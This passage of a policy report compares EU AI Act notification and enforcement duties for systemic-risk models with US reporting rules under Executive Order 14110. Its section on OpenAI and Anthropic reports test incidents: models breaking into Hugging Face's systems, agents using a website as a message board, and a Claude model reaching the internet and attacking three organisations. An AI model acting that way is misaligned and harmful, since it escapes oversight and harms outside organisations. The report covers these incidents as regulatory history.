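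Many of these facts, such as the number of users, become available only after release, and officials cannot easily evaluate a model that they do not know exists. The Commission could designate a model before launch if it obtained the technical details early enough, but Article 52 does not require providers of models below the threshold to send them. In practice, designation is therefore more likely to correct a missed classification than to give early warning of one.

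The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that supports the AI Office. An alert does not oblige it to do so, because the wording in Article 52 is "may". The panel is in place, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as its vice-chair.

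A provider that disagrees with a designation based on Annex XIII can ask the Commission to reassess it, at the earliest six months after the decision. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A plausible reason would be that other models had improved and the provider's model no longer matched the most advanced ones. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

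The six-month rule applies only to models that the Commission designated individually. Article 52 gives no equivalent right to a provider whose model entered the systemic-risk category automatically by passing the compute threshold, although that model's capabilities will fall behind the frontier in the same way. That provider has to rely on the Commission's stated willingness to consider later information, or on conditions for reassessment in the Commission's decision on its original arguments, so its way out of the category is less clear.

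### The public list

The Commission has had a duty since August 2025 to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, but Article 52 sets no date for the first list.

The Commission does not appear to have published such a list. Its web pages on Article 52, the guidelines for providers and its enforcement powers, viewed as they stood at various dates between April and September 2026, did not include a list, a link to one or the number of notices received. On the enforcement page, the Commission says that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since 2025, which could cover notices, safety documents and much else.

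When journalists asked in September 2026 about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission also would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to a report by the German news site heise cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The AI Office seems to have a working list of its own. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent those requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The office could not have directed the extra questions correctly without some view of which companies had such models. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That figure is a poor guide to the number of notices, because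 it includes companies whose models are below the threshold.

Public data allow only a rough guess at the number of notices. Epoch AI counted about two new models a month above 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and the same pace would mean some 30 since August 2025. The number of notices could be lower, since several releases can come from one training run and some models never reach the European market. It could also be higher, because companies must report runs before finishing them, and some of those runs may never lead to products.

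Early notice makes it harder for the Commission to publish its list of systemic-risk models. Adding a model as soon as the notice arrives could reveal a company's plans before training has begun. The Commission could instead wait until the model is on the market, when its existence is no longer secret and the provider could object only to the classification. Until a list appears, a business that builds on a model has to ask the provider whether it is a systemic-risk model, and outsiders have no official record they can use to check whether providers have submitted the required notices.

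## What a European notice sets in motion

A provider that notifies the European Commission of a systemic-risk model has four further duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. These duties come from the model's systemic-risk status, so they apply even if the provider fails to send the notice.

### The duties under Article 55

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and document the results. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from developing, releasing or using the model. Examples of these risks in the European Commission's July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and the loss of human control over AI.

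The provider must report any serious incident to the AI Office "without undue delay" and describe possible corrective measures. It must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties add to those that apply to general-purpose AI models without systemic risk, such as adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests are enough, how much risk is acceptable or when the AI Office sees the results. Most of the providers concerned have signed a code of practice that covers these points in more detail.

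### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models and calls for two main documents from each company. The safety and security framework describes how the company assesses and reduces risk across its models and decides whether a risk is acceptable. The model report covers a single model, the tests and safeguards applied to it, and the company's reasons for releasing it.

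The deadlines for these documents depend on the dates of the notice and the release:

- The company must finish its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market.
- It must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of finishing it.
- The model report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report.
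- The company must update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable on the market.

Suppose the company from the previous section, which notified the Commission 16 days before training began, has no framework yet and releases its model on day 130.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| −16 | The company notifies the Commission |
| 12 | Last day to finish the framework |
| About 19 | Last day to give the AI Office access to it |
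| 70 | Training ends |
| 130 | Release, with the model report due |
| About 151 | Last day for the full report if the AI Office accepts a delay |

The company has to finish its framework six days before the run crosses the compute threshold, so it can describe there how it will test the model but not what the tests found. The results go in the model report, which the company can deliver on launch day. Officials who want the results before launch have to get them through informal contact or a formal request.

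The Code's deadline of two weeks before release matters most when a model crosses the threshold late. If a company decides 20 days before a launch to add training that will take the model over 10^25 FLOP, Article 52 allows it to notify as late as six days before the launch. The Code requires a finished framework 14 days before the launch, so the company has only six days after its decision to complete one. The Code's deadline partly makes up for the lack of a minimum gap between notice and release in the Act. But a company that already has a framework for its earlier models may have little to add, so the AI Office might learn nothing new from it.

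The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

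### Signatories and the rest

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. Signatories can still rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the authorities have assessed it as adequate. The AI Office can then check a company's conduct against commitments the Office already knows.

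A company that does not sign the Code has to show that it meets Article 55 by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, points out that non-signatories can also expect more information requests and will have to answer them in more detail. He argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the AI Office could encourage more companies to sign by making this difference visible. For safety purposes, xAI is in the same position as the full signatories, but it has to show separately how it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

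### The Commission's powers

Article 91 of the Act allows the Commission to request documents and information from a provider. Officials would normally use this power to follow up on a notice that lacks detail, or to ask a company that has sent no notice how much compute it used.

If the answers are not enough, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

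Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its obligations or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, though a recall is of limited use once people have downloaded the weights.

The Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests access or measures. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. Binding commitments could produce results faster than a contested decision if they are specific enough for officials to check.

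Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. As Cornelißen notes, it can also fine a provider for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request. A provider that missed its notification deadline would therefore make its position worse by understating its training compute when officials asked.

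### What a missed notice could cost

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If T is turnover in euros, the ceiling is:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and 15,000,000

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Every provider with a lower turnover faces the same €15 million ceiling.

| Provider | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
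|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |
| Small | €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |

The large provider is about the size of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for which Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion. The small provider is hypothetical, and its maximum fine would be about twice the cost of a training run at the EU threshold, which one estimate puts at $7 million. For most other fines under the Act, the maximum for a small company is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, but Article 101 has no such rule.

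These figures are maximums, and the Commission must keep the fine proportionate, taking account of the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A fine near the maximum would be hard to justify for a company that notified three weeks late but was already talking to the AI Office, and easier to justify for one that concealed a model for a year.

For a large provider, losing access to the European market could cost more than a moderate fine. A small provider may find the backdated duties harder. If the Commission discovered its model six months after release, the company would have owed the Article 55 duties since the model crossed the threshold. It might have to explain why it sent no notice and why it had no evaluation, risk assessment or incident records for that period.

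The duties have applied from the start to models placed on the market since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to work out which of their models qualify for the later date and to document their reasoning. This is sensible because, as the previous section explained, the Commission may treat a new release as a version of an older model.

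### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler gives this date, and it fits with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Some later accounts start from 1 September, but that was the date of a press briefing. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed there that the requests were already under way.

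Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions in the requests covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI. They also covered how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler said the additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models concerned their Article 55 duties.

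The other subject was copyright and transparency. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but that others had not because officials had already been in close contact with them. In September, the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one, according to Cornelißen. Huxiu's list of recipients, which includes both companies and Google, is therefore officially unconfirmed for the August round.

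A company that ignores one of these requests doesn't immediately face a fine, but Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it doesn't answer that one. Mätzler says that the August letters, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggested. They showed that the AI Office expected providers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk, prepared their documentation and appointed a representative.

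### OpenAI, Anthropic and the unreleased models

The AI Office's best-known inquiries concern incidents during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

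The AI Office sent the two companies requests because it found the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. Virkkunen announced the step in Dublin in October. She described questions about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use, much as she had described the August requests, so it is unclear from her words alone whether these were new letters. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October.

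In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a press report summarised by Uuk, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

The next step could be a formal investigation. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

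The Commission may struggle to show that the Act applies, because the Act exempts research activities and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is stronger if the company was preparing the model for the European market, since the provider must also assess the risks of developing such a model. It is weaker if the company never intended to release the model, in which case the duty to notify may not apply either.

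OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used DseWiki, a website in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission later confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. Cornelißen writes that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report arrived, although OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the episode for weeks. If the episode counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report filed weeks later would have missed the Code's five-day deadline. If it didn't, only the Act's vaguer requirement to report "without undue delay" would apply. Regnier said that incident reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

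None of these reports mentions a missing notice, and the Commission doesn't appear to have taken any public action over one. It is hard to tell from this whether providers are complying, because the notices are confidential, there is no public list to compare them with, and the AI Office could resolve a late filing in private.

The office has some ways to detect that a provider has failed to notify it. It asks about the systemic-risk criteria in its requests, and people who work with a provider can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool that the European Commission announced in July. Companies that build on a model can report its provider through a separate channel. An engineer who knew the size of a training run would be an especially useful source, because outsiders can often estimate compute only roughly.

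### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, which the EU adopted on 8 July 2026, did not remove or delay the notice or the enforcement powers described above. WSGR Data Advisor confirms that the start of enforcement on 2 August was unaffected, and the Commission's consolidated text of Article 52 still includes the two-week deadline. The delay that received most attention applies to high-risk AI systems, such as certain products used in recruitment or medicine. The main rules for those systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

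The Omnibus slightly changed the status of codes of practice by removing the Commission's power to approve them through implementing acts, a form of binding secondary legislation. According to the recitals, this approval was not strictly necessary because codes have such limited legal effect. Providers can still rely on a code after a positive assessment.

A larger change is to the AI Office's workload, which now includes sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same corporate group develops both. The Commission also supervises AI systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the AI Office gains powers that include on-site inspections and periodic penalties. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* comments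 on the procedural rules the Commission is drafting for these powers. The draft rules cover AI systems, so they would not govern a case about a missing notice for a model.

The recitals also call on the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and money, including enough permanent employees with technical expertise. But they leave the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

### Staffing, speed and the burden on companies

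The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, and Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said about 35 people worked on enforcement. These lower figures cover single teams or functions, so they don't contradict the total. Even if all 72 people in the compliance and safety teams worked on general-purpose AI models, they would have to deal with more than 30 companies as well as the office's new responsibilities.

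The Commission has proposed 38 more employees for enforcement, subject to the 2027 EU budget. This would bring the office to 183 employees if nobody left. According to Christoph, the nonprofit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI alone. The office can also draw on the 60 members of the scientific panel, but they do not replace permanent staff.

Critics want the office to use its powers sooner. Touzet helped organise a letter urging the Commission to act "with confidence and resolve". She argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years, and that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face incident. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its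 AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts also question how far the powers extend, a problem that more staff would not solve.

The European Commission says the AI Office will continue its technical compliance dialogues with companies and turn to formal powers where these are not sufficient. Regnier took a harder line in September, when he said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and mentioned possible model recalls.

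The record so far only partly supports the critics. The office sent its first requests within three weeks, which is fast for a new regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first proceedings against a large platform within months but imposed no fines in those early cases during the first year. Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic this winter would follow a similar pace. The more serious concern is that models improve considerably over a few months, so a company may replace a model before the investigation into it ends.

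When Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in important parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose AI models. The Commission refused. It later accepted that companies needed more time for the high-risk rules, and the Omnibus acknowledges that the burden of those rules was heavier than expected. The dates for the general-purpose model rules did not change.

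The complaint is stronger for a small provider than for Meta, because writing a framework, testing a model for biological and cyber risks and securing its weights cost a small company a larger share of its turnover. But few small companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, and one that does can try to show that its model is well behind the frontier. The Commission can also limit the burden by asking only for information it will use, which would help its own small staff.

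In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. An inaccurate compute estimate could keep a model near the threshold out of the notification system. To check the estimate, the Commission would need hardware records or technical details that it can request, and staff who know how to read them.

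## What the 2023 US order made developers report

Executive Order 14110 called for much more than the European notice, which rests on the provider's own compute estimate. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on how companies trained their most powerful models, who held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to file separately, so officials could compare their reports with the developers' reports.

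### Which models the order covered

The duty fell on companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to do so. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of its data, without people labeling each example), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and has a wide range of uses. The model must also perform strongly on seriously dangerous tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks include helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets, and evading human control.

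A company can test for these abilities only after training, so in practice whether it had to report depended on the interim thresholds of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models.

### Reports on training, weights and tests

Developers had to report any ongoing or planned activity related to training, developing or producing a dual-use foundation model, including the physical and cybersecurity protections for the training process. Protecting the finished weights is not enough, because an intruder who tampers with training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model without stealing anything.

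Developers also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and what the developers were doing to protect them. Ownership and possession can differ, for example when a start-up keeps its weights on a cloud company's servers.

The remaining report covered the results of red-team tests and the measures that the company had taken in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

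- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

This provision covered tests that a company "has conducted" but did not require it to run any. A company that had never tested for self-replication could truthfully report that it had no results. Article 55 of the AI Act is stricter because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them.

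In another respect, the American duty was broader than the European one. It applied to training, regardless of release, so a company had to report a model above the threshold even if it meant to keep the model for its own researchers. In the EU, a provider can plausibly argue that it doesn't have to give notice of such a model.

### The duty on owners of computing clusters

Any individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This included cloud companies that trained no models of their own. Under the interim thresholds, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

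With the peak speed that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100 chip, the last threshold corresponds to about 101,000 chips:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000

At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the reporting threshold for models in about a month:

10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The 16,000-chip cluster from the earlier example has about a sixth of the computing power that would have made it reportable, but it could complete a 10^26-operation training run in six months. Its owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster. Cluster reports could therefore have helped officials find fast, undeclared training runs, but a developer could have avoided filing them by training more slowly on a smaller cluster.

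### The survey of early 2024

The order gave the Secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to implement these requirements. On 26 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that surveys defence-related industries, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. According to *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of earlier public remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the survey was meant to give the government key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies.

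SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a letter from a software trade association, gives some idea of the questions. It refers to questions about general benchmarks, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, pauses in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. The association wanted room for longer answers, and pointed out that outside evaluators usually supply evidence about risk and are not in a position to decide whether a model is fit to deploy. The request was fair, because an official who read a bare "no" to a question about evaluator approval might wrongly conclude that nobody outside the company had tested the model.

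Officials said little about what they learned. Thea D. Rozman-Kendler, the BIS assistant secretary in charge of export administration, told a House subcommittee on 8 May 2024 that the department was still working on the AI survey (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024). She expected the answers to inform safety and security standards that would make companies and the public more confident about adopting AI.

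That autumn, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* confirmed that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. The announcement does not give the number of companies or models, or any test results. This is partly because the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the survey, bars officials from publishing such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. With so few respondents, even totals might have revealed confidential information. The announcement therefore shows outsiders that companies filed reports, but provides no evidence that the reports changed a decision.

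Much of what developers reported probably concerned plans and unfinished models. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the 10^26 threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use".

### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have turned a single survey into regular reporting on advanced AI models and computing clusters. BIS's accompanying press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the January survey a pilot.

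A company would have had to email BIS a notice each quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, if it was carrying out either of two activities or planned to do so within six months. The activities were a training run of more than 10^26 operations and the acquisition or development of a large cluster. BIS would then have sent questions, with the following deadlines for the company:

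| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Answering the first set of questions | 30 days |
| Resubmitting an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days, repeated until it is complete |
| Answering follow-up questions that clarify earlier answers | 7 days, with extensions on request |

A company that stopped all covered activity would still have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. According to *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, a note on the proposal by the law firm Hinckley Allen, companies that failed to comply risked civil and criminal penalties.

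The questions were to cover training, weights and red-team results, as in the order. BIS added "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, along with any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. In its explanatory text, BIS attributed this addition to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, although the order's list does not include it. The category was so broad that BIS could have asked about almost anything relevant to a model's safety.

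The draft kept the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second but changed how it applied. BIS raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre, so an owner could not have escaped the duty by splitting a well-connected cluster between two buildings. Finally, it clarified that owners should calculate peak speed "without sparsity", meaning without counting the gain from a chip feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and can double the advertised speed.

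BIS was less precise than the EU about how to count training compute. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, and it defined training to include fine-tuning as well as pre-training, but it provided no list comparable to the European one of what to include and leave out. It also set the threshold for a "training run" without explaining whether to combine separate stages. If a company spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and, months later, 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the European rules would count both, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Under the American draft, the company could have argued that it had conducted two runs, each below the threshold.

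The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the United States, and entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centres would have counted as companies. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report it, even if Americans could download the model. The EU's rules would cover the same company once it placed the model on the European market.

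BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or 83 a quarter. Developers of biological models above the 10^23 threshold were to receive a separate survey.

### What one developer would have filed

Suppose the draft rule had taken effect and a company decided in March to build a cluster of 120,000 H100 chips. BIS sends its first questions on 1 May. The cluster is ready in August, and on 1 September the company begins a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which takes about 73 days at 40% utilisation. The company plans to release the model on 10 December.

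| Date | Event | What BIS receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | First notice | The planned cluster and the planned run |
| 31 May | First answers due | Training plans, security measures and who will hold the weights |
| 15 July | Second notice | Changes, and anything new planned up to 15 January |
| 1 September | Training begins | |
| 15 October | Third notice | Confirmation that the cluster is running and training is under way |
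| 13 November | Training ends | |
| 10 December | Release | |
| 15 January | Fourth notice | Confirmation that the run is complete |
| Mid-February or later | Answers to BIS's January questions | Red-team results for the finished model |

As in Europe, officials would have learned of the training early, four and a half months before the run began, but might have received evidence about safety late. BIS might not have seen the results of tests on the finished model until two months after the release. It could have obtained some results earlier, in the answers to its October questions, if the company had begun testing unfinished versions by then.

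The quarterly schedule also meant that a run planned at short notice could finish before the developer had to report it. If the company already had the cluster and decided on 16 April to start the same run on 1 May, training would have ended on 13 July, two days before the first notice was due. Under the Commission's reading of Article 52, a European notice would have been due by 30 April. Few companies planned runs of this size so quickly in 2024, but as clusters grew and training times fell, more runs could have finished before notice was due.

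If the company undertook nothing further, it would have kept confirming this until October of the third year.

### The public comments

BIS received only about 50 comments by the 11 October 2024 deadline, according to Hinckley Allen. Most of the trade associations accepted that the government should collect some information but objected to how often it would ask. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) recommended annual reports. SIIA and CCIA would have accepted annual or semi-annual reports, and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) also requested 60 days to answer BIS's questions.

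All three associations thought 333 hours was too low. The Chamber explained that a company would have to coordinate its infrastructure, modelling and red-teaming staff, the business teams that forecast computing demand, and its lawyers. But it was wrong to treat 333 hours as the maximum in BIS's estimate, because the same 5,000 hours would have come to 1,000 per company if only five were covered.

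The associations know better than BIS how long these reports take to prepare, but the burden would have been modest even if BIS's estimate was far too low. Ten times the estimate is about 3,300 hours, or less than two years' work for one employee. By comparison, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, if one estimate for a run at the EU threshold is scaled up in proportion.

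Annual notices would have badly weakened the system. Because companies would have had to report plans only six months ahead, one could have planned and completed the 73-day run, and begun selling the model, between two annual reports. Semi-annual notices would have been easier to defend, because each would have covered the period until the next. CCIA also asked that companies be allowed to confirm that a known cluster was still operating rather than describe it again, which would have saved work with little downside for BIS.

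The associations also worried about confidentiality and wanted BIS to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. SIIA objected to the use of email, warning that sending an encrypted attachment and its password in separate emails offers little protection once someone has broken into the inbox. The draft required email only for notices and left BIS to prescribe how companies should submit their answers, which would contain the most sensitive material. SIIA's concern was still reasonable because BIS had not yet specified a safer channel.

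The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) objected separately that BIS should identify models by performance. The think tank noted that draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, already assessed risk by capability. Performance would be the better test for a finished model, but it could not replace compute as the trigger for reporting a training run that had not started.

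The centre also argued that questions about "ownership and possession" of weights are poorly suited to open-source projects, because many informal contributors may share the work across borders. This would be a serious problem for a volunteer project, but hardly any could afford 10^26 operations. A large company that publishes its weights can easily name the owner, but it cannot list everyone who possesses a copy.

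Other commenters wanted BIS to collect more. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) asked for notice of unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of their discovery. He also wanted the raw data from red-team tests and anonymised profiles of the testers. He argued that companies usually report average results, which can hide the rare case in which a model gives real help with a biological attack. Raw data would have addressed this problem, but it would also have put detailed records of the model's most dangerous answers into government files.

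*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likewise warned that quarterly reports might miss sudden breakthroughs and proposed letting BIS request reports at other times. Both organisations wanted a channel for company staff to report directly. This would have been useful because BIS otherwise depended on what each company chose to include in its answers.

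Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) backed the proposal and urged Congress to authorise the requirements explicitly. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called on BIS to withdraw the rule, which it considered burdensome and an abuse of the Defense Production Act. BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

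### Foreign customers of cloud companies

Developers can rent computing clusters instead of owning them, so Chaudhry wanted cloud companies to verify the identity of large domestic customers and ask how they planned to use the computing power. The order had already called for similar checks on foreign customers, under emergency economic powers rather than the Defense Production Act.

Under section 4.2(c), Commerce was to propose a rule making US cloud providers report any foreign person who used their services to train a large AI model with capabilities that could help in malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary set other criteria, a model counted if it required more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster above the order's threshold. The report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to obtain the same information from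 foreign resellers.

Under a related provision, those resellers would have to check a foreign customer's identity and record the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported on 29 January 2024 that Commerce had proposed the cloud rule. In a comment that April, BSA (2024), a software trade group, noted that the rule also implemented an order on malicious cyber activity that President Trump had signed in January 2021. The reporting duty covered only US persons, and the cloud rule would have partly filled that gap. The government would have learned from cloud providers about a Chinese developer that rented American chips, but not about one that trained on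 its own chips in China.

### What BIS could do with the answers

BIS justified the reporting rule by the needs of the defence industry. Manufacturers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were starting to use AI, and BIS argued that the government had to know which models were available, reliable and secure enough for them. Officials could use developers' answers to decide whether to encourage the development of dual-use foundation models or support particular types. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* read this as a hint of possible government funding.

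Red-team results would have served a more defensive purpose. If several companies found that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, the government could invest in countermeasures or look for ways to prevent theft and misuse of the models. IAPS suggested that BIS, which specialises in trade and industry, pass such findings to other agencies under clear criteria, and perhaps act as a clearinghouse for them. Otherwise, a warning about biological weapons could have stayed within BIS.

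The department's earlier surveys show how such information can lead to action. Rozman-Kendler told Congress about a 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics, prompted by failures in military systems. The assessment found weaknesses in how companies and the government bought and tested parts, and it eventually led to Senate hearings and changes in the law. That process works for a problem that develops over years but is slow for AI models.

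The draft rule gave BIS no power to delay a training run, require a safeguard or stop a release. If a company had reported that its unfinished model was dangerously good at finding software vulnerabilities, BIS could have asked more questions and alerted other parts of the government. Officials would have needed the company's agreement or some other legal authority to prevent the model's release.

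## The Defense Production Act dispute and the revocation

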